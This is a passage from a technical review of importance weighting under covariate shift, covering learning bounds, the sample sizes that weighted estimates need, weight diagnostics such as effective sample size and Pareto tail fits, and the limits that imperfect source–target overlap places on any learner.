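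Cortes and colleagues use the same techniques to show that self-normalised and plain weights are close in large samples when d2 is finite. The two estimates of a predictor's risk differ by at most the distance between the average weight and 1. In the easy/hard example, the standard deviation of the average weight is 1.3 points at n = 10,000.

### Sharper rates

*Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) keeps the logarithm instead of converting it into a power. The margin then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, if the second moment is finite. In the case with k = 10, the inequality gives a margin of 0.59 for 10,000 examples and 0.086 for a million. If some moment of order above 2 is finite, the extra logarithm from step 3 disappears and the margin is of order √(k·ln n / n), although the constant grows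 without limit as the moment's order approaches 2.

Much of that paper repairs older work. Vladimir Vapnik had stated one-sided versions of these bounds in 1998, but Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri judged the published proofs incorrect or incomplete. For example, several publications had used without proof the fact that a binomial count reaches its mean with probability above 1/4 whenever the success probability exceeds 1/n. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improves on these results with covering numbers, which can be much smaller than the worst-case count G.

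When the weights are unbounded, underestimates of the loss are easier to bound than overestimates. A weighted loss is never negative, so its sample average is unlikely to fall far below its mean. For any fixed predictor, the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 implies that the chance of a shortfall greater than ε is at most exp(−nε²/(2·d2)), however large the weights can get. But a single example with an enormous weight can push the average far above the mean.

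Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that this problem is real by constructing a case in which the error of plain weighting is about as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows. When only d2 is limited, that inequality is the general guarantee for the size of the error in either direction, with a margin of √(d2/(δn)). With d2 = 2.78 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.07 for δ = 0.05 but 0.53 for δ = 0.001. If the margin depended on ln(1/δ) instead, as the Bernstein margin does, the same change in δ would increase it by only about half. The paper recovers the logarithmic dependence by shrinking the large weights, which introduces some bias. Overestimates can affect training as well as evaluation, because one heavily weighted mistake may cause training to reject the best predictor in the class.

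### When the second moment is infinite

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri also cover cases where d2 is infinite but the source average of w^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the margin then shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α). Metelli and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to all estimators, has the same exponent. This explains the experiment with normal mixtures, in which weighted training succeeded when the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's and failed when it was 0.3 times the target's.

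The target mixture had centres at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the source mixture had centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Training sets ranged from 20 to 5,000 points. The tangent lines form a very simple class of classifiers, so its complexity cannot explain the failure.

For normal distributions, the source average of w^α is finite when (α − 1)/α is less than the squared ratio of the standard deviations. At a ratio of 0.75, the square is 0.56, so moments slightly above the second are finite and the margin shrinks at nearly the usual rate. At a ratio of 0.3, the square is 0.09, and the margin shrinks no faster than n^(−0.09). Going from 20 to 5,000 examples would reduce it by only about 40%, and halving it would take roughly 2,000 times as much data. The average error was still close to 50% at 5,000 points, as one would expect from such a slow rate.

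The introduction of the 2010 paper inverts the ratio once, giving it as the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. The figure caption and later calculations correctly divide the source's by the target's. The difference matters because if the source were wider than the target, the weights would have a maximum and the problem would be much easier.

### What the bounds assume

All these bounds assume that the developer knows the true weights. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, show that if the loss is at most 1, using estimated weights raises the bound by at most their average absolute error over the source. More labelled examples do not reduce this increase unless the estimated weights improve too.

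Their bound is a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that can depend on the training data. It uses the KL divergence of that distribution from one fixed in advance, instead of the number of predictors. One version holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, so a developer can check the bound repeatedly during training and stop when it is low enough. This loosens the bound by only a factor of order √(ln ln n).

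However, the bound requires w × loss to be at most 1. If the largest weight is 5, one has to divide the losses by 5 and then multiply the margin by 5, which brings back the dependence on M. For one predictor chosen from 1,000 equally favoured ones, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.16, about twice the Bernstein figure. In Enabe and Provasi's experiments, the fixed-sample version failed to reach its promised coverage once, and the failures followed the size of the label shift in the data. Neither this bound nor the others allow for label shift.

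The 2010 bounds also need a bounded loss, which excludes squared error in regression unless the labels and predictions have known limits. The later results allow unbounded losses, but w × loss must then have a finite moment of some order above 1, which a finite d2 alone no longer ensures. Finally, the hypothesis class must be simple relative to the sample size. When its pseudo-dimension is as large as n, the margin for unbounded weights exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no possible value of the loss, even without shift.

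## How many examples are enough, and can the data reveal that there are too few?

For a loss between 0 and 1, a sample much larger than d2 is always enough to make the weighted estimate accurate, but far fewer examples may be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that in many problems the critical sample size is close to exp(KL), where KL is the KL divergence of P from Q. exp(KL) is never larger than d2 (1.67 against 2.78 in the easy/hard example), and it can be smaller by a factor of thousands or more when the weights range over many orders of magnitude.

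### The exp(KL) theorem

The theorem is informative when ln w is concentrated over the target, meaning that most target inputs have a value of ln w close to the average, which is KL. Let f be the function whose target average we want, and let ‖f‖ be its root mean square over the target, which is at most 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Write P(·) for the share of the target that meets a condition. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the weighted estimate is at most

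‖f‖ · [e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(ln w > KL + t/2)].

If instead n = exp(KL − t), the chance that the average weight in the sample reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ),

for any δ between 0 and 1. The average weight is the estimate for the function that equals 1 everywhere, so its correct value is 1.

The first half, that exp(KL + t) examples suffice, follows from setting aside the largest weights:

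1. Choose the cutoff a = exp(KL + t/2), and drop all inputs with w > a from both the estimate and the true average.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of these changes costs at most ‖f‖ · √P(w > a) on average. Together they give the second term of the bound.
3. The remaining weights are at most a, so the variance of what is left is at most a·‖f‖²/n. Its standard deviation is at most ‖f‖ · √(a/n), which gives the first term.

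The second half, that exp(KL − t) examples are too few, uses a lower cutoff:

1. Choose a = exp(KL − t/2). The weights average 1 under the source, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction 1/a of source inputs have w > a.
2. The chance that any of the n examples has such a weight is at most n/a = e^(−t/2).
3. If none has, only inputs with w ≤ a contribute to the average weight. Their expected contribution equals the share of the target that they make up, which is close to zero when ln w is concentrated. The average weight is then far below 1.

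A sample that is too small tends to give an underestimate because it lacks the inputs that make up most of the target. Self-normalisation does not supply the missing inputs, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with the function that equals 1 where w ≤ a and 0 elsewhere. The function's average under the target is close to zero, but the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1 unless the sample contains a weight above a.

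### A binomial example

Suppose that each source input is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and each target input is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Then:

- KL = 100 · [0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5)] = 8.23, so exp(KL) is about 3,700.
- d2 = (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)^100 = 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million.

More than half of d2 comes from counts of 84 or more, which make up about a thousandth of the target. Missing them would change the estimated risk by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but they contribute most of the variance. With 2.8 million examples, the average weight has a standard error of 1, as large as its correct value. Yet about three-quarters of samples of that size give an average weight within 20% of the correct value, because most of the variance comes from the few samples that contain an extreme count.

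However, 3,700 examples are too few. Under the target distribution, ln w has a standard deviation of about 3.9, so moving one standard deviation either side of KL gives sample sizes from 77 to 180,000. Counts of 70 or more make up 55% of the target, but about 86% of samples of 3,700 contain none. Counts of 75 or more make up 16% of the target, and even a sample of 180,000 will usually contain none.

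The advantage of exp(KL) over d2 becomes clear only in larger problems. KL and ln d2 both grow in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation (SD) of ln w grows only with its square root:

| Tosses | exp(KL) | exp(KL + 2 SD) | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,700 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

With 100 tosses, allowing for two standard deviations of spread gives a larger sample size than d2. With 1,000 tosses, d2 overestimates the required sample size by many orders of magnitude, though no one could collect a sample of either size.

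*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) considers a sequence of problems in which the distributions and the sample size both change. It shows that the average weight converges to 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero for inputs drawn from the target. If ln w typically differs from KL by an amount of order L, but can exceed it by any multiple of L, then n must be exp(KL + t) with t growing faster than L. In the coin example, t must grow faster than the square root of the number of tosses. At n = exp(KL) exactly, 46% of target inputs have a weight greater than n, so the condition is far from met.

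The theorem's error bound is also loose. With 610 million examples (t = 12 in the 100-toss problem), it guarantees an expected error below 0.49 for a loss between 0 and 1, while the variance bound √(d2/n) gives 0.07. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they aimed to match the necessary and sufficient sample sizes and did not try to find the best error bounds.

### When ln w is not concentrated

The exp(KL) criterion can apply even when d2 is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a normal source with half the variance of a normal target and the same mean. Over the whole target, d2 is infinite but exp(KL) is only 1.17.

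A finite KL divergence is little help if ln w varies widely, though. Suppose the source and target are normal distributions in the plane with the same centre, and the source's standard deviation is 0.3 times the target's, the ratio at which weighted training failed in the experiment by Cortes and colleagues. Then exp(KL) is about 2,200, fewer than the 5,000 points in their largest training sets. But ln w has a standard deviation of 10 over the target, and allowing for values one standard deviation above KL multiplies the required sample by about 25,000. Li and colleagues point out that the variance V of ln w determines how sharp the threshold is, because by Cantelli's inequality the share of the target with ln w more than t above KL is at most V/(V + t²).

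### Rare events

For a rare event A, we usually want a small relative error, because an error of one percentage point is minor if the true risk is 16% but makes the estimate useless if the true risk is 0.01%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the required sample size then depends on KL(P_A||Q), where P_A is the target distribution conditioned on A. The theorem keeps the same form, with the weight p_A/q in place of w.

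This matters for evaluating a predictor, because a mistake is an event and the error rate is its probability. In the easy/hard example, hard inputs account for 15/16 of the original predictor's mistakes on the target. The divergence of the distribution of mistakes from the source is 3.30, which raises the critical sample size from 1.67 to 27. If the predictor made a hundredth as many mistakes on each kind of input, the critical size would be 2,700, even though the shift and d2 would be the same.

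Li and colleagues note that even without a shift, the critical size is 1/P(A), the expected number of examples needed to see the event once. Beh and colleagues prove that with a shift it is at least 1/Q(A), so estimating an event that is rare in the source always takes many examples. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same critical size by a different method and describes how estimates behave below it.

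For some rare events, the KL and variance criteria nearly agree. Li and colleagues analysed a standard simulation method that shifts a normal source towards the event. As the noise in the simulated system shrinks and the event becomes rarer, the sample sizes required by the two criteria grow at the same rate. If the boundary of the event is flat, the critical size from KL is 2/e, or about 74%, of the size at which the relative standard error is 1. The gap can widen when the boundary is curved.

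### Which functions each criterion covers

Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that a sample size of order d2 can be necessary as well as sufficient. For any α between 0 and 1, they take the function that equals 1 where w ≤ α·d2 and 0 elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − n/(α·d2), the sample contains no weight above α·d2, so the self-normalised estimate of this function is 1. The error is then the share of the target distribution with weights above α·d2. If that share stays well above zero as the problem gets harder, a sample much smaller than d2 will almost certainly give a poor estimate of this function.

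Their theorem guarantees this when the variance of w over the target stays below a fixed fraction of d2². The condition holds in some Bayesian problems where the measurement noise shrinks to zero, but it can fail in high dimensions. In the 100-toss example, the variance is about 13,600 times d2², which is why a sample smaller than d2 can give a reasonable estimate.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) takes a different approach, based on how uneven n weights can be. If n weights add up to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most ln n, and their chi-square divergence is at most n − 1. A sample can therefore reproduce the KL divergence between P and Q only if n is at least about exp(KL), and the chi-square divergence only if n is at least about d2. With fewer examples, there is at least an even chance that the average weight is too high or that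 the sample misestimates the divergence. The functions on which the method fails are therefore the constant 1, ln w and w.

| Criterion | Enough for | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL), with a margin for the spread of ln w | Functions with a finite mean square over the target | The constant 1 with plain weights, or an indicator of small weights with self-normalised ones |
| d2 | Every bounded function | The target average of w, and some bounded functions if w varies little enough over the target |

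A loss between 0 and 1 is bounded, so a sample much larger than d2 is safe regardless of how ln w is distributed. The KL criterion can justify a smaller sample, but only if the developer also knows the spread of ln w.

### Estimated variance as a warning sign

In practice, analysts often judge whether a weighted estimate has settled by estimating its variance from the same sample. The usual formula is

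(1/n²) · Σ (w(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ))² − (estimate)²/n.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is flawed. For any tolerance ε, the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε at or before a sample size that depends only on ε. This holds for every P and Q and every function with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, although an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large sample. For ε = 0.1, their bound on when the estimated variance falls below ε is about 2 × 10³⁰³ samples, so the result is a proof of principle.

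The proof divides the possible weights above 1 into ranges from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The weights average 1, so they can't be common in every range. Weights above some level are therefore very rare, and a sample whose size n is matched to that level probably contains none of them. The estimated variance is small when the sample has no weight that is large relative to n.

The problem arises at ordinary sample sizes too. About 41% of samples of 1,000 from the 100-toss source contain no count above 65. If the counts up to 65 appear in their expected proportions in such a sample, the average weight is 0.16, with an estimated standard error of 0.06. The correct average is 1, and the true standard error is 53. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran the same example with samples of up to a million, and the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout.

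A developer who has the exact weights would notice that they average 0.16 instead of 1. This check is worth making, but a developer who knows the weights only up to a constant factor can't make it. The check is also weak when the missing inputs make up 1% of the target, since the average weight would be about 0.99.

### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that a diagnostic should not itself be an importance-sampling estimate, because it would then fail along with the estimate it is meant to check. They propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and treating n as large enough when the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The share always lies between 0 and 1, and computing it requires knowing the weights only up to a constant factor. In the sample of 1,000 above, the share is 0.33, which correctly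 indicates that the sample is too small.

With fewer than exp(KL) examples, the sum of the weights is usually about as large as the largest weight. Let a be the level that about one weight in the sample reaches. The expected sum of the weights up to a is n · P(w ≤ a). When a is below exp(KL) and ln w is concentrated, P(w ≤ a) is small and comes mostly from inputs with weights close to a. The sample contains only about one such input, so the sum is of the same order as a.

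Chatterjee and Diaconis prove for all P and Q that if the average weight is accurate, the largest share must be small, although the bound is too weak for practical use. They prove the converse only for certain models from statistical physics. In their simulations of the coin example, the largest share correctly showed that samples were too small. They also tested it on Donald Knuth's method for generating random paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid. The share was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths and very small with 100,000.

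They also give a counterexample. Let the source be uniform on the numbers 1 to N, and let the target put slightly more than half of its probability on N and spread the rest evenly over the other numbers. The weight of N is (N + 1)/2, and every other weight is 1/2. With N = 1,000,000, 99.9% of samples of size n = 1,000 do not contain N. In those samples all the weights are equal, so the largest share is 0.001 and the ESS is 1,000. These are the best possible values, although the sample misses more than half of the target's probability. The KL criterion fails too, since exp(KL) is only 500. The second moment, 250,000, gives a much better idea of the required sample size.

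A further difficulty is that a developer with one fixed training set can compute only a single value of the share, not its average over many samples.

### The tail of the weights

Another diagnostic uses the largest weights to judge how heavy the tail is beyond them. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top 20% of the weights or the top 3√n, whichever is fewer. The distribution's shape parameter k, estimated from the sample as k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. For positive k, moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is finite if k is below 0.5.

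"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" gives 10^(1/(1−k)) as a rule of thumb for the required sample size, which is 100 examples for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 10 billion for k = 0.9. Equivalently, the highest acceptable k̂ for a sample of size n is 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which the paper caps at 0.7. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 examples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for anything above about 2,000. The base of 10 is an ad hoc choice checked in simulations. The rule assumes that the analyst replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution, and unmodified weights need more examples when k is above 0.5.

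For normal distributions with a source narrower than the target, k equals 1 minus the squared ratio of the standard deviations. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, k was therefore about 0.44 when weighted training succeeded and 0.91 when it failed. At 0.91, the rule requires more than 100 billion examples.

The diagnostic k̂ can be useful even when the weights are bounded. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a source with heavier tails than the normal target, so the weights were bounded and had finite variance. As they raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024, k̂ rose past 0.7. By 128 dimensions, only a few points had weights that mattered. In 1,024 dimensions, the maximum possible weight was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample, so the bound made no practical difference.

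Estimating the tail can still mislead if the sample contains no sign that the tail is heavy. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that k̂ would also fail on the counterexample with a single heavy point, though they report no such case in their own applications except in very small samples.

### What the effective sample size can detect

The ESS is 7 for the sample of 1,000 in the coin example, which is a clear warning but still understates the problem, since n/d2 is only 0.0004. In the counterexample above, the ESS gives no warning.

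The ESS and k̂ also measure different things. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, compared them on samples of 1,000 from a standard normal source, with targets that differed from it in mean or spread, and found no fixed relation between them. When the target was narrower than the source, an ESS of about 90% of n coincided with a negative k̂, which indicates a bounded tail. A high ESS was most likely to coincide with a k̂ between 0.5 and 0.7 when the target was wider. In that case, the ESS alone would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

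### Using inputs from the target

These diagnostics use only the source sample, because in simulation the target is usually too complicated to sample from. Under covariate shift, though, the developer often has unlabelled target inputs and can compute their weights. The average of ln w over these inputs estimates KL, and the spread of ln w shows how sharp the KL criterion is. The share of inputs with weights close to or above n directly checks the condition given by Beh and colleagues.

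In the coin example, 100 target inputs would be enough to estimate exp(KL) to within a factor of about 1.5. About 55 of them would have weights above 3,700, which would show that 3,700 source examples were too few. In the counterexample with the single heavy point, about half of the target inputs would have a weight of 500,000. However, a sample of 100 target inputs has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the target. The check also depends on accurate weights, and estimated weights are least reliable at inputs that the source rarely produces.

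## What happens when deployment inputs lie outside the training data, or barely inside it?

The sample-size results above assume that the source can produce, however rarely, every input the target contains. If it can't, no amount of source data is enough. A very small source probability can be almost as bad as none.

### The part of the risk that weighting cannot reach

Call an input covered if it lies in the support of the source, and let u be the share of the target that is uncovered. The target risk is then the sum of two parts:

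R(h) = Σ over covered x of p(x) · L(x) + Σ over uncovered x of p(x) · L(x).

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses the same split to evaluate a decision rule from data in which some actions never occur. The expected value of the weighted empirical risk equals only the covered part. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the uncovered part can be anything from 0 to u. Changing the weights does not help, because there are no uncovered examples to weight.

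The exact weights average 1 − u under the source instead of 1, so a developer who has them can estimate u from the shortfall. Self-normalisation removes the shortfall by rescaling the weights to average 1. In the earlier case of a source without hard inputs, it would also raise the estimate only from 1% to 2%, the error rate on easy inputs, while the target risk is 16%. A developer can also estimate u from unlabelled target inputs, but not the loss on the uncovered inputs.

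### Two labelling rules that fit the same data

Suppose that labels are yes or no, and that two labelling rules, f and g, agree on every covered input and disagree on every uncovered one. Covariate shift holds under either rule, as long as the same rule applies in the source and the target. The following argument applies to any learning method:

1. Every source example is covered, so f and g produce the same labelled data. Unlabelled target inputs are also the same under both.
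2. The learner therefore returns the same predictor h in both cases.
3. On each uncovered input, h is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. Its uncovered errors under f and under g therefore add up to u.
4. Under at least one of the rules, h errs on at least half of the uncovered target, which adds u/2 or more to its risk.

The same argument applies to the expected error of a randomized learner. Guessing each uncovered label by a coin flip gives an expected error of exactly u/2 under both rules, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

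### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) used this argument to show that covariate shift guarantees little, even when combined with either of two other plausible assumptions about a chosen class of predictors. The first is that, for any two predictors in the class, the set of inputs on which they disagree has almost the same probability under the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. The second is that some predictor in the class has low error on both distributions.

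Similarity between the source and target inputs is not enough to guarantee a low target error. In one counterexample, the source lies on the odd multiples of a small step along a line and the target on the even multiples. Each predictor in the class answers 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it, so two predictors disagree on an interval. Odd and even points alternate, so with 1,000 of each, the source and target probabilities of any interval differ by at most 0.001. Every source label is 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. For any learner and any sample sizes, every possible sample leads to a target error of at least 1/2 under one of these two labelings. Under at least one labeling, the error is therefore at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

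The existence of a good predictor is not enough either. Suppose the source is spread over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The target lies entirely between 0.99 and 1, on points that the source never produces.

- If the target labels are all 1, answering 1 everywhere gives an error of 2% on the source and none on the target.
- If they are all 0, a cutoff at 0.97 gives an error of 1% on the source and none on the target.

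A good predictor exists in both cases, but the data do not identify it. Ordinary training on a large sample chooses the cutoff at 0.97 because its source error is lower. The exact density ratio is zero at every source point here, but some reweighting methods match the probabilities of intervals instead. Such a method would concentrate its weight on the source examples in the top hundredth and predict 1. Each approach labels the whole target correctly under one labelling rule and incorrectly under the other.

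The two assumptions are sufficient together. Ben-David and three other co-authors had shown in 2006 that the source and target errors of any predictor differ by at most the sum of two terms, one for each assumption. The covariate shift assumption is then redundant, and Ben-David and colleagues call it in a sense irrelevant. This conclusion applies to the worst case over labelling rules. When the weights are known and d2 is moderate, the learning bounds for weighting are valid because of covariate shift.

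### Hard cases with small weights

Bounded weights do not remove the difficulty if the developer has to find them from data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a setting that seems very easy. No weight exceeds 2, the class contains only the predictors "always 0" and "always 1", and one of these is correct on the whole target. A single labelled target example would show which, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. Without one, any learner that achieves a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a combined number of source examples and unlabelled target inputs of at least

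√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N),

where N is the number of distinct possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With 40 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 812,000.

Suppose the source is uniform over N inputs and the target is uniform over an unknown half of them. Every input in the target half has one label, and every other input has the opposite label. About half of the source labels are then 1, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to the target. It can do so only if some input appears in both the source and target samples, which, as in the birthday problem, is unlikely until the samples have a combined size of order √N. If the developer knew the weights, one source example with weight 2 would reveal the target's label. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from finding the weights, which the learning bounds assume are known.

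Smooth labels help only in low dimensions. In the lower bound, (λ + 1)^d replaces N if the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube and the label changes by at most λ per unit of distance, with λ above 1. With λ = 3 and d = 20, the minimum is again 812,000. Ben-David and Urner also prove nearly matching upper bounds for some settings, in which most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs. Their method divides the cube into small boxes, discards source examples from boxes that contain no target input, and trains on the rest.

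Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that if no weight exceeds M, any predictor's target error is at most M times its source error. A learner that can make its source error arbitrarily small can therefore do the same for its target error, without any target data. The guarantee is weak when M is large.

### A region that the source almost never produces

Suppose that a region of inputs has probability 0.00001 under the source and 0.05 under the target. A predictor always fails in this region and never fails elsewhere, so its source error is 0.001% and its target risk is 5%. The support condition holds and the developer knows the exact weights, which are 5,000 in the region and, if the two distributions otherwise have the same shape, 0.95 everywhere else. With 10,000 source examples, the expected number from the region is 0.1:

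| Examples from the region | Probability | Weighted estimate of the risk | Self-normalised estimate | Sample ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 8 |

The weighted estimate is unbiased, since a sample contains 0.1 of these examples on average and each adds 0.5, which gives an average of 0.05. But the estimate can only be 0, 0.5, 1 and so on, so no sample gives a value close to 0.05. d2 is 251, so n/d2 is 40, while the sample ESS is 10,000 if the sample contains none of these examples and about 8 if it contains one.

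As in the earlier counterexample with a single heavy point, the most likely sample passes every diagnostic based on the relative sizes of the weights. If the density ratio varied slightly over the other inputs, the ESS would still be close to the actual sample size. The only sign of trouble is that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1.

Training suffers in both cases. If the sample has no examples from the region, the learner is no better off than if the region were uncovered, since two rules that disagree only there produce the same training labels. If the sample has one example from the region, that example counts as much as about 5,300 others. A predictor that gets this example right and half of all other inputs wrong then has a weighted risk of 0.475, compared with 0.50 for the original predictor, so weighted training would choose it over the original. If the new predictor is right throughout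 the region, its target risk is 47.5%, compared with 5% for the original.

More source data would help, but only slowly. At least about 100,000 source examples are necessary, by the rare-event result described earlier. A million would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take ten million source examples or about 1,900 labelled target examples. Even 100 unlabelled target inputs would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from the region, which would alert the developer to the region's weight of 5,000.

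Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every uncovered point a very small source probability can make their examples satisfy the support condition. This change does not affect the behaviour they describe.

### Whether "the same labelling rule" means anything there

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that the comparison between source and target labelling rules is not well defined outside the shared support. The conditional probability of a label given an input is defined as any function that gives the correct joint probabilities when averaged over sets of inputs. On a set with source probability zero, every such average is zero, so the function can take any value there without contradicting the source distribution.

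This matters for learning bounds that include a term for changes in the labelling rule, such as the target average of |f_Q(x) − f_P(x)|, where f_Q and f_P are the source and target rules. If 5% of the target is uncovered, the choice of f_Q on those inputs can change this average by up to 0.05, and that choice cannot be determined from any data. One could always define the rules to be identical on the uncovered inputs, so assuming covariate shift there does not constrain P and Q. A developer may still have good reason to think that the same annotators would apply the same instructions to the new inputs, but this claim about how labels are made can't be tested with source data.

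In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) develop a replacement. They pair source inputs with target inputs by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest average distance, and then compare the label distributions within each pair. A small penalty makes the pairing unique. Ignoring the penalty, odd points in the example above pair with neighbouring even points, and the change in labels is 1 if the target labels are all 1 and 0 if they are all 0. The target error is then at most

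source error + a · (average distance between paired inputs) + b · (average difference between their labels),

where a and b depend on how quickly the predictor and the loss can change. In one experiment, Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and tested it on 120 others, and the estimated bounds tracked the test errors closely. The bound was much looser on an image recognition task.

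The new measure captures something different from the old one. It can be positive even when a single rule labels every input, because the inputs it pairs are different and so can have different labels. Estimating it also requires labelled target examples, which a developer could use to measure the target error directly. It is therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one before target labels exist.

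### Assumptions that allow conclusions about uncovered inputs

The weakest useful assumption is that the loss has known limits. For a loss between 0 and 1, the target risk lies between its covered part and its covered part plus u. Khan and colleagues trace such intervals to Charles Manski's 1990 work. In the easy/hard example without hard source inputs, the interval runs from 1% to 51%. More data locates the ends more precisely but never makes the interval narrower than u, so the interval is informative only when little of the target is uncovered. If the developer treats the rare region above as uncovered, the interval runs from 0 to 5%, and the true risk is at its upper end.

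Assuming smoothness can narrow the interval. Khan and colleagues assume that the expected outcome changes by at most some constant K per unit of distance. If the expected loss is 2% at a covered input and K is 0.1, the expected loss three units away is at most 32%. Every covered input implies limits for each uncovered input, and the tightest of these are used.

The developer has to choose both K and the way of measuring distance, and the data can only partly check these choices. Covered data can show that K is too small for the covered inputs, but not that it is large enough outside them. Khan and colleagues tried several values of K on a yeast classification dataset with eight features, each between 0 and 1. In simulated samples of 10,000, the outcome model fitted to the covered inputs changed too quickly for K = 1 in every trial and for K = 2 in about 89% of trials. Values of 3 and above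 were consistent with the fitted model. But with K = 5, two inputs that differ by only 0.2 in a single feature place no limits on each other's outcome.

Relying on smoothness also takes more data as the number of features d grows. The mean squared error in estimating the ends of the interval shrinks only as n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. With eight features, halving the typical error takes about 1,000 times as much data. A classifier's loss can jump at the boundary between two predicted classes even if the label probabilities are smooth, so it is safer to assume only that the label probabilities are smooth and derive the limits on the loss from them.

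Assuming a parametric form gives a single answer instead of an interval. If the label is known to be a linear function of the input, the covered data determine the line and therefore the labels everywhere. If the assumed form is wrong, the answer can be biased. Suppose the source covers inputs from 0 to 1 and the label equals the input there. One rule continues the line, and another stays at 1 for all larger inputs. Both fit the source perfectly, but at an input of 3 they differ by 2.

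### Why overlap is a strong demand in high dimension

The need to extrapolate becomes more common as inputs gain features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analysed this problem for treated and untreated people, but their results also apply to source and target inputs. If source and target inputs are pooled in equal numbers, strict overlap means that the probability that an input with given features came from the target always lies between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. With η = 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9.

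Strict overlap limits d2 to 1/(η(1 − η)) − 3, which is 8.1 for η = 0.1, however many features there are. D'Amour and colleagues show that this limits how much the source and target means can differ. For d uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference per feature is at most √((d2 − 1)/d). This limit is 0.84 standard deviations for 10 features, 0.27 for 100 and 0.027 for 10,000. Their proof uses only the chi-square divergence, so the same limit applies whenever d2 is at most 8.1, even if the weights have no maximum. The limit is less restrictive when the features are so strongly correlated that a few common factors explain most of their variation.

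*A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (Ghosh and Cruz Cortés, 2018) also found that strict overlap is a very restrictive assumption when there are many features. In machine learning, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that in many high-dimensional problems the source typically does not cover the target.

One practical check is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, its accuracy on the pooled inputs cannot exceed 1 − η. Weighting needs only an upper limit M on the weights, and with that limit even the best classifier errs on at least 1/(2M) of an equal mix of source and target inputs. If a classifier is 99% accurate on such a mix, the largest weight is therefore at least 50. Low accuracy is less informative, because the classifier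 may be poor or the uncovered region may be small.

One response is to trim the data by dropping inputs where overlap is poor, but the result then describes only the inputs that remain. Trimming can also discard most of the data. If the best possible classifier for telling training inputs from target inputs is 99% accurate, at most 10% of the pooled inputs can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of coming from the target.

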